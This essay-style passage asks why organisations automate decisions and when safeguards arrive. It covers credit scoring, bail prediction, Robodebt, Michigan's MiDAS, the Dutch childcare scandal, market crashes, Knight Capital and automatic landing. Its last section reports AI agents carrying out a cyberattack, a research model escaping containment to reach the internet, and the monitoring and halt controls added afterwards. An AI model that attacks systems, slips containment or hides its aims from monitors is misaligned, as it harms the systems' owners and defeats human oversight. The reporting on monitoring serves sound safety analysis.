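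The main reasons for wanting such systems were volume and cost. *Credit and Housing Price Effects of Automated Underwriting Adoption* (Johnson and Tzur-Ilan, 2025) reports that lenders struggled to find enough underwriters whenever many homeowners refinanced at once. Freddie Mac's rival, Fannie Mae, hoped to cut the cost of making a mortgage by $1,000 and the time from eight weeks to five days, according to *Desktop Underwriter* (McDonald, 1997). Johnson and Tzur-Ilan find that automation initially saved only about four days on average.

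Loan Prospector rated most applications "accept" or "caution", and a person could still approve a "caution", so the software did not make the final decision to refuse an applicant. Car lenders often let their systems refuse applicants. Khoei describes systems that approve the safest applications, reject the riskiest and send only the cases in between to an analyst, so an applicant can be refused without anyone looking at the form.

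Car lenders also differ widely in how many decisions they automate. Capital One and Ford Credit automate almost all of them, Nissan's finance company leaves more than half to people, and Fifth Third Bank automates none. These shares barely changed between 2018 and 2022. The lenders make similar loans and can buy similar credit records, so neither stakes nor feedback explains much of the difference.

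One explanation is that some lenders want people available when past results stop being a good guide. Khoei tests this at two lenders by comparing borrowers just above and just below the credit scores at which automation became more likely. Before the pandemic, machines and people did about equally well. Afterwards, the chance of default within three years rose by an estimated 14.3 percentage points for automated loans relative to loans approved by people. This is a very large effect, since the average default rate in the sample was 2.7%. Its direction is more believable than its size, because the estimate applies only to the roughly one loan in twelve where crossing the cutoff changed who decided.

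### Missing outcomes and the bail study

A lender never finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid. If it has always refused people without a bank account, its records can't show whether that was a mistake, however many loans they contain.

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues faced the same problem in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), which compared a machine-learning model with judges in New York City. After an arrest, a judge decides whether to release the defendant until trial, and New York's judges were supposed to consider mainly whether the defendant would return to court. They released about three-quarters of defendants. Those they jailed could not miss a court date, so nobody could say whether jailing them had been necessary.

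The study's solution is to compare lenient judges with strict ones, who see similar defendants because judges don't choose their cases. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 out of 100 defendants, of whom 18 miss court, and a strict judge releases 80 out of 100, of whom 15 miss court. The model then picks ten of the lenient judge's 90 to jail instead. If six of those ten had missed court, 12 of the 18 remain, which is three fewer than under the strict judge with the same number in jail. The comparison works because it is known which of the 90 missed court.

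This method can test only the model's choices of additional defendants to jail. To estimate what would happen if the model ranked everyone, Kleinberg and colleagues had to assume that jailed defendants would have behaved much like released ones with similar records. No judge used the model, but in a simulation based on that assumption, it could reduce missed court dates by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without more missed court dates. The gains would be smaller if judges had noticed warning signs at the hearing that the records left out. Kleinberg and colleagues tested how much such information would matter and still found substantial gains.

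American judges still make millions of these decisions a year themselves, even though the records were good enough to train a model that outperformed them in simulation. This is easier to explain by the stakes-first principle than by outcome feedback, although another possible reason is that the law gives the decision to judges.

Stakes also affect how much feedback an organisation can get. The simplest way to learn about rejected cases is to accept a few at random. Showing 1,000 unpromising adverts at half a cent each costs $5. If a lender approves 1,000 applicants it would normally refuse, and 15% of them default at $5,000 each, it loses $750,000 before counting interest from those who repay. A court that did the same would have to release people whom a judge considered dangerous. Low-stakes decisions tend to have better feedback partly because their stakes are low, so stakes and feedback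 are not fully separate explanations.

### Scores that spread with poor feedback

Courts did adopt scores as advice. Illinois gave its parole board statistical predictions in the 1930s, long before shops scored their customers. COMPAS, a commercial program from the late 1990s, predicts whether a defendant will commit another crime. *Psychological AI* reports that courts have consulted it for more than a million defendants, and that it predicted no better than poorly paid online workers with little or no experience.

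Feedback on reoffending can take years and misses crimes that the police never solve. It is also limited for people in prison, who have little chance to commit the crimes the score is meant to predict. Neither good data nor low stakes can explain why these scores spread. Part of the demand came from dissatisfaction with judges. Mullainathan, who also worked on the bail study, notes that the same judge treats similar cases differently from day to day.

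Poor feedback is a problem for people as well. Lin, Jung and colleagues (*The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, 2020) repeated an experiment that had found untrained people as accurate as an algorithm, and got nearly the same result. But algorithms did better than people on three other datasets, and their lead was especially large when participants didn't learn immediately whether each answer was right. Judges don't get immediate feedback either, but a model can combine thousands of delayed outcomes from many courts, so it may have its greatest advantage where individuals get the worst feedback.

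Employers who screen job applications by computer have even less outcome data to learn from. They never see how rejected applicants would have performed, and a manager's rating after a year may reflect the manager as much as the employee. Some therefore train the program on past hiring decisions instead. Amazon began trying this in 2014 with ten years of CVs, mostly from men. The program learned to mark down CVs containing the word "women's", and Amazon abandoned it. Welfare fraud scores have a related gap, because agencies usually learn whether someone committed fraud only if they investigate that person.

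### Feedback against stakes

Here, a decision's stakes are the most that any one person or firm could lose from it, so a shop account counts as low stakes and a mortgage as high stakes.

| | Low stakes | High stakes |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast feedback on most decisions that go ahead** | Card fraud (1992), learned spam filters (about 2002), real-time adverts (2009) | No clear example in these fields |
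| **Slow or very incomplete feedback** | Shop credit (late 1950s) | Parole predictions (1930s), reoffending scores (late 1990s), mortgages (1995), car loans |

Decisions with poor feedback on outcomes were automated first. If we leave out parole predictions and reoffending scores, which only advised the people deciding, the earliest case is shop credit, where stakes were low and feedback was slow. That fits an order based on low stakes better than one based on good feedback.

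Comparing dates is unfair to advertising, however, because nobody could automate web adverts before the web existed. The first banner adverts appeared in 1994, and within twenty years advertisers were buying more than half of their display adverts automatically, whereas lenders had been judging borrowers for centuries before credit scores. Good feedback may have made automation faster and more complete once it began, but its effect is hard to separate from that of low stakes. The best test would be a high-stakes decision with quick and nearly complete results, and none of these fields has a clear example.

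Volume is just as hard to separate from outcome data, because every decision that goes ahead can add a result to the records. Cost alone would have kept people from choosing adverts one at a time. A worker on $20 an hour who spent ten seconds on each advert would cost 5.6 cents per choice, about twelve times what the insurer paid for its space. A website would therefore have needed some kind of program to choose adverts, even without any click data.

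Mortgages offer a closer comparison. Fannie Mae released its own system, Desktop Underwriter, at about the same time as Loan Prospector, for the same kind of loan, with the same stakes and the same pressure to handle more applications. Loan Prospector's rules came from data on how past loans had turned out, while early versions of Desktop Underwriter mostly automated Fannie Mae's existing manual. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan argue that lenders probably chose between them according to which company already bought their loans. Lenders that adopted Loan Prospector then made about 10% more loans that were large relative to the borrower's income. Outcome data changed who could borrow and how much, but lenders were willing to automate the decision without such data.

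## Benefits, taxes and fines in official inquiries

Governments automated decisions about individual people well before mortgage lenders did. The United States began processing tax returns by computer in 1962, and Dutch officials were using computers to administer student grants by the mid-1960s. Most of these systems attracted little attention. The best documented are those that failed, because judges, auditors and commissions of inquiry could demand internal papers and question officials. Their reports are therefore better evidence of why an organisation automated a decision than the prize-winning papers from airlines and parcel companies.

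### How Dutch grants and fines lost their officials

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how Dutch officials once decided which students were gifted and poor enough to deserve a grant. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and concluded that anyone who could afford a car could pay for an education. Officials also gave a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes.

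The first computers only stored records and printed the officials' decisions. By the early 1980s the computer proposed each decision and an official pressed a button to accept it. A 1986 law then set out the assessment in great detail. Clerks typed in the forms, the computer decided, and a person considered the application only if the student objected. From about 1996 students increasingly entered their own data, so the agency needed fewer clerks too. Bovens and Zouridis call these stages street-level, screen-level and system-level bureaucracy.

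Traffic fines changed more suddenly. Until 1990 speeding was a criminal matter, and a police officer could let a driver off with a warning. A new system then replaced individual judgement with fixed penalties. A camera photographed the number plate, and a central agency's computer sent the fine. If the driver appealed, a prosecutor was the first person to consider the case. Prosecutors could previously reduce a fine if a road sign was missing, but the new law didn't allow it.

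Bovens and Zouridis give several reasons why agencies like these automated. The agencies handled huge numbers of similar cases in one central organisation, managers wanted efficiency, and the law had an "if this, then that" structure that programmers could copy. Low stakes are not among the reasons they give. The computer was deciding grants four years before it took over fines, although a grant can determine whether someone can afford to study and a speeding fine is usually a nuisance. Appeals may have made both systems more acceptable, since people could ask an official to correct a mistake.

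However, the rules were not always clear before automation. Sometimes people made a decision easier to specify because they wanted to automate it, as with the line painted on a factory floor. Automating one step of the grants process forced the agency to standardise the steps before it, and parliament rewrote the law on speeding when the new computer system arrived.

In Germany, whether a decision can legally be automated depends partly on whether rules can fully specify it. Since 2017 the Administrative Procedure Act has let authorities issue a decision entirely by machine if another law permits it and the decision involves no discretion or margin of judgement. A separate rule covers taxes. An official must therefore still decide on a discretionary grant of €200, even though a machine can issue a tax bill for €50,000.

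Partial automation may be riskier than it looks. Bovens and Zouridis cite Dutch research which found that the legal quality of decisions rose strongly when expert systems fully supported them. Most errors occurred where the system covered only part of the decision and officials relied on it too heavily.

### How Robodebt created false debts

Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government used a scheme that became known as Robodebt to decide whether people had received too much in benefits and how much they owed. Its Department of Human Services had long compared people's declared earnings with their tax records. In *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system*, the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman explains that these comparisons produced about 300,000 mismatches a year (Glenn, 2017). Officials had the resources to investigate only the 20,000 or so that looked most suspicious. With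 the new system, the department planned about 783,000 reviews in 2016–17.

The official reason was to save money. The government expected a package of measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt, according to the Royal Commission's overview, reproduced in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). Those savings depended on keeping people from contacting staff. The department deliberately left its compliance team's phone number off the letters to make people respond online.

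If someone did not explain a mismatch, the computer spread the pay shown in their tax records evenly over the period their employer had given, which was often the whole year. Suppose a woman earns A$1,600 a fortnight for the first half of the tax year, then loses her job and receives A$550 a fortnight in benefits for the second half. Under a simplified version of the rules, she can earn A$100 a fortnight without losing any benefit, and loses 50 cents of benefit for each dollar above that.

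| While she was on benefits | What happened | What averaging implied |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings per fortnight | A$0 | A$800 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | A$550 | A$200 |
| Benefit paid per fortnight | A$550 | A$550 |
| Overpayment per fortnight | A$0 | A$350 |
| Debt after 13 fortnights | A$0 | A$4,550 |

She owes nothing but receives an automated demand for A$4,550, to which the scheme could add a 10% "recovery fee" in its early months. Averaging would have been accurate if she had earned A$800 every fortnight. But people who need benefits often have irregular work, and The Conversation's *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* notes that students' earnings are especially uneven because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

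She could have prevented the debt by entering her pay for each fortnight. But some letters asked about earnings from five years earlier, and the department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Some people never received the letter because they had moved. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact. By late January 2017 the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

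Robodebt started small, as the stakes-first principle recommends. After the pilots, staff applied the new method by hand to 100,000 cases, and the department tried the online system on 1,000 people before it began sending 20,000 letters a week in September 2016. But the Royal Commission found that nobody had properly evaluated the earlier stages. The department went ahead despite the necessary warning from the pilots, which had already shown that most people would not respond.

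### Five years from warning to withdrawal

Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, warned in late 2014 that averaging might not comply with the law, which based benefits on what a person actually earned each fortnight. Officials then sent the cabinet a proposal that did not mention averaging and wrongly said that the way they assessed income would not change.

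By January 2017 newspapers had published many stories about false debts. That April Glenn nevertheless concluded that the debts were accurate, "based on the information which is available to DHS at the time". The computer did the arithmetic correctly, but the main problem was missing information. The report did recommend clearer letters and more help for people gathering evidence.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official had intentionally misled another department in 2015, and that a second had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The Commission classed both acts as serious corrupt conduct but referred neither official for prosecution, because it lacked enough admissible evidence. It cleared four other people of corruption, including the former minister Scott Morrison.

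The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019. By then it had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). The government cancelled the debts and repaid the money. A 2021 settlement added about A$112 million in compensation, and in June 2026 the court approved another A$475 million. The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the scheme's cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, above the A$1.7 billion the whole package was expected to save.

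### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency began using a system called MiDAS in October 2013. The system decided whether people had claimed benefits fraudulently, set the penalty and began collecting the money. The official aim was faster and better decisions, but a contractor wanted automation to change the decisions as well as speed them up. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class* quotes the contractor as recommending automation partly because "staff is reluctant to render a determination of fraud".

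MiDAS also averaged pay. If an employer reported only a total for the quarter, the computer divided it equally among 13 weeks. Someone who earned $6,500 in the first five weeks, lost the job and then claimed benefits would appear to have earned $500 in every week of the claim.

The computer then sent the claimant a questionnaire. It often went to an online account that the person no longer used, since MiDAS searched up to six years back. If no answer came within 10 days, or 14 by post, the computer recorded intentional fraud. People who did reply were also found to have committed fraud if they chose "I needed the money" from a list of reasons, even if they had denied on the same form that they gave false information. The usual penalty was four times the overpayment. One woman received a bill for $7,095 plus a penalty of $28,380.

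The agency stopped issuing automatic fraud findings in August 2015, four months after claimants sued. A federal monitoring report that November found the agency had been deciding that people intended to commit fraud without any staff member assessing their intent. The report also criticised the averaging, the limited choice of answers and the vague notices.

The most useful evidence comes from the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's later review of 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed, which the agency reported in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

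| Who made the original finding | Cases reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Cases involving an investigator were reversed less often, but the two groups may have contained different kinds of cases. Even so, 44% of these findings were reversed, which is a very poor result for a supposed safeguard. One reason may be that staff were following the same decision rules as the computer. In one batch of cases with staff involvement, averaging accounted for 72% of the reversals, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

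Some claimants still owed money after a reversal. In most of the reversed cases, people had received money they weren't entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. MiDAS could detect a possible overpayment but could not determine intent. The agency could not specify how to judge intent, so it automated a substitute question that it could specify, such as whether the claimant had returned the form.

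The agency refunded about $20.8 million. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that people could sue the state for damages for violating its constitution, and the state agreed to a $20 million settlement. A court approved the settlement in January 2024 for about 3,000 people (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*). Many others were ineligible because it covered only people whose money the agency first took on or after 9 March 2015 (State of Michigan, 2022).

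### What the Dutch risk model did

Officials and judges made most of the harmful decisions in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, although it often appears in lists of algorithmic disasters. The tax administration paid parents an allowance towards childcare and could later demand it back. From 2013 a self-learning model scored applications for risk, and officials checked those with the highest scores. The model's inputs included whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the officials could see a high score but not the reasons for it.

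The model was therefore an advisory system that helped determine whom officials investigated. Officials also investigated people without its help. In 2014, for instance, they stopped payments to a few hundred families because they suspected the families' childminding agency in Eindhoven. Such measures were officially meant to fight fraud, which had become a political priority after television reports in 2013 about gangs claiming Dutch allowances.

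The debts were so large because the tax administration read the law as all-or-nothing. For example, if childcare cost €12,000 a year, the allowance was €10,000, and a parent could prove paying only €11,500, the administration demanded the full €10,000 back. Reducing the allowance in proportion would have created a debt of about €417. A more accurate model would have sent fewer innocent parents for investigation, but it would not have reduced the amount demanded in a case like this.

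The national ombudsman criticised the treatment of the Eindhoven families in 2017, but the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court for these cases, accepted the all-or-nothing reading until October 2019. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry called the affair an "unprecedented injustice" and blamed ministers, the tax administration, parliament and the courts. The government resigned the following month. The Dutch data protection authority found the tax administration's use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory and fined it €2.75 million in 2021. Victims became entitled to at least €30,000 each, and by 2025 the authorities had recognised about 40,000 parents as victims.

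This is strong evidence against using nationality to decide whom to investigate, but much weaker evidence about letting machines decide alone, because people were involved at every later stage and still demanded the money.

### Reversible on paper

The decisions were highly reversible in the sense that officials could cancel any of these debts and claimants could appeal. Glenn relied on this reversibility when assessing Robodebt, noting that the department could make a new decision if it received more information.

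In practice, appeals settled only 4,955 of Michigan's fraud cases from the MiDAS period, about 7% of the total. Yet the later review reversed about 70% of the cases that nobody had appealed. Many people learned of the accusation only after the 30-day deadline to appeal, sometimes when the state took their tax refund.

Even a prompt appeal might not stop collection. In December 2014 the agency told Grant Bauserman that he owed $19,910. He protested on time, but the agency seized his tax refund the following June, before resolving the dispute. That September it accepted that he had done nothing wrong, and it later returned the money, according to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022). In a 2017 agreement with other claimants, the agency promised to delay collection while an appeal was pending.

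A successful appeal also corrected only one debt. Australian tribunals repeatedly rejected income averaging, but the government kept applying it to everyone else. The computer could repeat the same error thousands of times a week, and each person had to find old payslips and contest it separately.

| System | Start of the practice | End of the practice | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiDAS | 2013 | 2015 | Settlement approved in 2024 |
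| Robodebt | 2015 | 2019 | Second settlement approved in 2026 |
| Dutch childcare debts | By 2014 | 2019 | Still under way in 2025 |

Some of the harm was permanent. The Federal Court of Australia noted many documented deaths connected to Robodebt demands. The 2026 settlement includes people who developed a psychiatric illness after such a death.

### What the agencies gained

Australian officials wanted a computer because they were leaving about 280,000 mismatches a year uninvestigated. But they had already chosen the 20,000 most suspicious cases to investigate, and the Royal Commission thought these probably accounted for most of the recoverable money, so the rest were worth pursuing only if each one cost very little. The plan projected gross savings of A$1.1 billion from 866,857 reviews, or about A$1,270 each, and paying officials to telephone people and write to employers would have used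 up part of that.

The department reduced this cost for itself (*v* in the adoption rule introduced earlier) by making recipients do the checking, but this did not make checks any cheaper for society. When nobody checked, claimants bore most of the loss, and many had little money, no lawyer and no other benefits agency to turn to. The stakes were therefore much higher for claimants than for the departments that chose to automate.

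Michigan's agency could gain from its mistakes. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that the agency's fund for penalties and interest grew from about $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, and that legislators took $10 million from it to help balance the state budget. This shows that the state had little financial reason to look for false accusations, but it doesn't prove that anyone designed MiDAS to raise money.

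Clear rules explain the Dutch fines better than they explain Robodebt or MiDAS. Dutch legislators openly replaced a judgement about the driver with a fixed penalty. Australian officials knew they might need a similar change in the law but went ahead without one. A legislature can decide that a simple rule is fair enough for speeding, but a department that quietly substitutes a simple rule for the legal one is not making the decision it has authority to make.

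### Systems nobody has investigated

Official inquiries usually begin after a disaster, so they cannot show how often automated public decisions go wrong. Michigan's review documents one system's mistakes unusually fully, but it doesn't show how common such systems are.

Public registers could at least provide a list of systems to study. Since 2024, Britain has required central government departments to publish records of their algorithmic tools, but parliament's Public Accounts Committee reported in March 2025 that the register had only 33 entries in January. A short list could mean that departments use few such tools or that they have not recorded them.

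In August 2025 Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman reported that the government had unlawfully cancelled 964 jobseekers' benefits between April 2022 and July 2024. Parliament had changed the law to require officials to consider a person's circumstances before cancelling payments, but the computer system kept cancelling them automatically. Under Germany's test, the decision would have stopped being suitable for full automation on the day the law changed.

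In a partial repeat of Robodebt, Britain's tax authority stopped child benefit for about 23,500 families in 2025 after travel records suggested that they had left the country for good. The records often missed return journeys, and parents had to prove that they still lived in Britain. During a pilot, the authority had checked whether parents were still working for a British employer, but it dropped that check when it expanded the scheme.

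## Whether safeguards came before deployment or after a failure

Britain's tax authority dropped a safeguard when it expanded its child benefit checks. Organisations more often add safeguards over time, and the timing matters for the stakes-first principle because an organisation can prepare to automate a grave decision by practising on minor ones or by proving beforehand that its machine is good enough. If organisations reliably provided that proof, automating grave decisions early would be much less worrying. Aircraft makers had to provide it for automatic landing, while stock markets mostly added safeguards after a crash.

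### Selling because prices had fallen

In the 1980s many pension funds used portfolio insurance to limit their losses. A program worked out how much of a fund to keep in shares, selling as prices fell and buying as they rose. A member of the presidential task force on the 1987 crash explains the idea in stories.finance's *Investigating the 1987 Stock Market Crash*. The strategy's inventors expected it to cost less than a put option, a contract that pays out when prices fall. The strategy worked only if prices moved fairly gently and other funds weren't trying to sell at the same time.

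By October 1987 funds were protecting $60 billion to $90 billion of shares this way, at least twice the $30 billion reported a year earlier. Their sales could now push prices down far enough to make the programs sell more. If each 1% fall leads to sales that lower prices by a further *k*%, and *k* is below 1, then

**total fall = initial fall ÷ (1 − k)**

Suppose bad news lowers prices by 4%. If *k* is 0.2, the programs turn this into a fall of 5%. If four times as much money follows the strategy and *k* rises to 0.8, the fall is 20%. A fund that tested its own program carefully could still miss this danger, because *k* depends on how much money other investors have in the strategy.

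On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index of large American companies fell 22.6%. Portfolio insurance, in which funds used computer programs to decide how much to sell as prices fell, was probably not the only cause, since prices also fell sharply in countries where few funds used it. People placed many of the orders themselves, although they were following the programs' instructions.

In its January report, the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), led by the former senator Nicholas Brady, called for "circuit-breaker mechanisms" such as price limits and coordinated trading halts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Proposes Single Agency to Oversee Wall St* (1988). A halt gives buyers time to notice low prices and find money, though it doesn't switch off the programs. Each sale should then move prices less, which lowers *k*.

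That May, another group of officials proposed stopping trading if the Dow fell 250 points, about 12% at the time. Robert Kirby, who had served on Brady's task force, thought this was far too late. In *‘Circuit Breaker’ Proposed to Limit Markets’ Volatility*, he told the Los Angeles Times that he would prefer a 15-minute halt after a fall of about 100 points, so that traders would get used to halts before a catastrophe. The exchanges adopted the 250-point limit in October 1988, a year after the crash. *10 Years After*, a staff paper from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share trading, lists the halts among many reforms that followed the crash.

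### Shares for a penny

American share prices plunged on 6 May 2010 and mostly recovered within about half an hour. None of the market-wide halts took effect during this "flash crash", according to the official report reproduced by Misunderstood Finance (2010). The lowest threshold was by then a 10% fall in the Dow, which fell about 9%.

Prices were already falling that afternoon when a fund company began selling 75,000 stock index futures, worth about $4.1 billion. The company had set its algorithm to keep its sales at 9% of trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders bought some of the futures and quickly sold them to one another, which raised the volume, so the algorithm sold faster. It finished in about 20 minutes. The company had once taken more than five hours to sell as many futures, using both human traders and programs that also adjusted for price and time.

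A safeguard already in place at the Chicago futures exchange then worked. It automatically stopped trading in these futures for five seconds, and their price began to recover soon afterwards. The pause was too short for most people to reconsider a trade, but long enough for other programs to start buying.

Individual shares had no such pause. Many trading firms had their own automatic limits that stopped their trading when prices moved strangely. According to the official report, one firm's withdrawal may hardly affect the market, but many withdrew at once. The limits protected the firms that set them but made the crash worse, much as the relays near Niagara protected their own lines but spread the 1965 blackout.

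Market makers had to keep offering prices even when they didn't want to trade, so some had posted absurd ones, such as an offer to buy a share for a penny. Once the serious buyers were gone, orders to sell at any price reached these offers. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from their earlier levels.

Two weeks after the crash, the SEC's chair told Congress that exchanges were preparing pauses for individual shares. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reports that a trial of these pauses began in June. If the price of a large company's shares moved 10% within five minutes, trading in them stopped for five minutes. But the pause came only after the price had moved, so one mistaken trade could set it off.

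FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* describes how a committee of eight academics and regulators then proposed price bands, which exchanges began to use in April 2013. If a large company's shares have averaged $40 over the previous five minutes, for example, a 5% band allows trades only between $38 and $42. An order to sell at any price therefore can't execute at a penny, and trading pauses if the price stays at the edge of the band.

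These bands set off almost 1,300 trading pauses on 24 August 2015, when the market fell sharply at the opening. Many of the pauses were in exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares. Traders had difficulty valuing a fund while some of the shares it held were not trading, so the safeguard made some prices less reliable.

### Knight Capital already had a rule to follow

The SEC had also adopted a rule in 2010 that required brokers to control the risks of their own trading systems. According to WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, the controls had to deal with erroneous orders, duplicate orders, and orders that exceeded preset credit and capital limits. Brokers had to comply with most of the rule from July 2011. Knight Capital, a large trading firm, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012.

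Knight's router was a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It was supposed to count the shares it bought or sold and stop when an order was complete. Investment Executive reports that Knight had moved a section of the router's code, which left an old function without a working count. Knight stopped using the function but never deleted it. Years later, an employee installed new software on only seven of the router's eight servers. On the eighth, orders meant for the new software started the old function.

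The router sent more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders, according to UNSW's *SEC charges Knight Capital with violations of market access rule*. Knight's staff tried to fix this by removing the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which caused the same fault on those servers. When the orders stopped, Knight had net purchases of $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and net sales of $3.15 billion in 74 others, according to the SEC order quoted by Courthouse News.

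Compliance Week reports that Knight's computers had sent staff 97 emails about a related error before the market opened. Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them in time. The firm had also set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares ended up, but hadn't connected the limit to anything that could stop orders.

The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the rule. It found that the firm lacked adequate safeguards and had not properly reviewed whether its controls worked. Knight was subject to the rule and had a limit and a warning, but none of these could stop its automated trading. The fine was less than 3% of what Knight had already lost. The risk of such losses gave the firm a reason to be careful, but it still overlooked the danger.

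### Proving that an aircraft can land itself

Automatic landing was at least as dangerous as automatic trading, yet its safeguard came before deployment. British airlines wanted automatic landing because fog often closed London's airports. In the early 1960s the Air Registration Board, which certified British aircraft, decided that it should cause no more than one fatal accident in 10 million landings. That made it about ten times as safe as pilots, who were then having roughly one fatal accident per million landings.

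Engineers could not test this directly. To be 95% confident of meeting the target, they would have needed 30 million landings without a crash, which would take more than 800 years at 100 landings a day. Instead, they measured how often each part failed and calculated how often a combination of failures would cause a crash. They also used test landings to estimate how often an aircraft might miss the runway.

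The British Trident airliner had three automatic control channels. If one channel's output differed from the other two, they overrode it. Suppose each channel has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing during a landing. Relying on one channel would be far too dangerous, but two of the three would fail together in only about 1 in 33 million landings. As with a reactor's three sensors, this calculation assumes independent failures, so engineers also had to look for faults that could affect every channel at once, such as a shared power supply.

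In June 1965 a Trident flying from Paris to London made the first automatic touchdown on a passenger flight. Airlines first used automatic landing in good visibility, when pilots could see the runway and take over if something looked wrong. Regulators allowed landings in thicker fog only as evidence built up, and approved the Trident for nearly blind landings in the 1970s.

This partly fits the stakes-first principle, because early mistakes were easier to reverse. But the aircraft carried passengers from the first airline landing, so a mistake the pilot missed could kill them all. The makers earned permission with evidence about landing itself, rather than by first automating a less dangerous task on the aircraft and assuming the experience would carry over.

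### A French limit on judging people by computer

In 1974 the newspaper *Le Monde* revealed a French government plan, SAFARI, to link official files about citizens through a single identity number. The plan caused such alarm that the government dropped it and asked a commission to propose protections. Parliament passed a data protection law in January 1978.

The French law put a stricter limit on courts, where the stakes are often highest, than on government offices and companies. A court judging someone's behaviour could not base its decision on an automated profile of that person's character. Government offices and companies could use such a profile, but not as the only basis for a decision. Legislators were responding to an unpopular plan, not to evidence that computers had wrongly judged thousands of people.

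The European Union adopted a similar limit in 1995 and put the current version in Article 22 of its General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018. People have a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Someone affected by a decision under the contract or consent exception can give their side, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene.

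The word "solely" leaves a large gap, since an employee who accepts every recommendation, like the one clearing flagged payments at the bank, might still count as a human decision-maker. The EU's highest court narrowed the gap in 2023 when it ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. But Article 22 would have done little for parents in the Dutch childcare scandal, because officials decided to demand the money back. It also sets no maximum error rate, whereas the Air Registration Board did.

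### Why automatic landing had to be safe first

Aircraft makers needed a regulator's approval before they could sell an automatic landing system to airlines. But traders didn't have to prove to a regulator that a new algorithm was safe before using it, and Michigan's unemployment agency could start making automatic fraud findings without asking an outside body to test them.

Automatic landing had a safeguard before it had an accident partly because earlier plane crashes had helped to create that licensing system. A plane crash kills people publicly, and investigators can usually establish what went wrong. The numerical target also came from human pilots' accident record.

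It also helped that everyone agreed a fatal crash on landing was a failure. A 5% fall in share prices may be a malfunction or a sensible reaction to bad news. An unpaid benefit debt may likewise be genuine or false, and an agency can't tell which without investigating. Without an agreed measure of failure, a regulator can demand caution but has trouble deciding when a machine is good enough.

None of these conditions guarantees an early safeguard. Patriot's mistakes killed people, and nobody disputed that shooting down a friendly aircraft was a failure, but the US Army was judging a weapon it wanted to use. An early safeguard doesn't always require a licensing body. The physicists who started the first reactor in 1942 had no nuclear regulator, but they were standing next to the reactor and had a strong reason to install an automatic shutdown.

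### AI laboratories add safeguards after incidents

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had carried out a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face, and it halted some of its AI development for two weeks. Fortune (2026) describes the monitoring that OpenAI announced in August. Automatic monitors should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff can't confirm within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they must pause the training or test. This process could take an hour. That would have been too long at Knight, which lost its money in 45 minutes. The monitors might also miss some problems, because the reasoning that a model writes down doesn't always reveal its aims.

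OpenAI again paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after monitors detected that a research model had gained limited internet access. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported the pause on 26 September, shortly after OpenAI disclosed separate incidents involving government websites. The monitoring worked even though the barriers meant to contain the model had failed.

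During the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and learns from scores. Ideally the documents would be safety cases, detailed arguments, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. OpenAI called this an aspiration and said safety cases for AI would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. A major difficulty is that a more capable model may behave in ways its predecessors never did. AI developers have no list of parts comparable to the one that let the Trident's engineers measure how often each part failed and add up the risks.

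In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described stronger safeguards for each stage from research to release, which EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) summarises. OpenAI now trains its models without live internet access, and models and their safeguards must pass a safety review before each new stage. If a research model reaches the internet, the work stops automatically. A central control system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, and the output also stops if the control system becomes unavailable.

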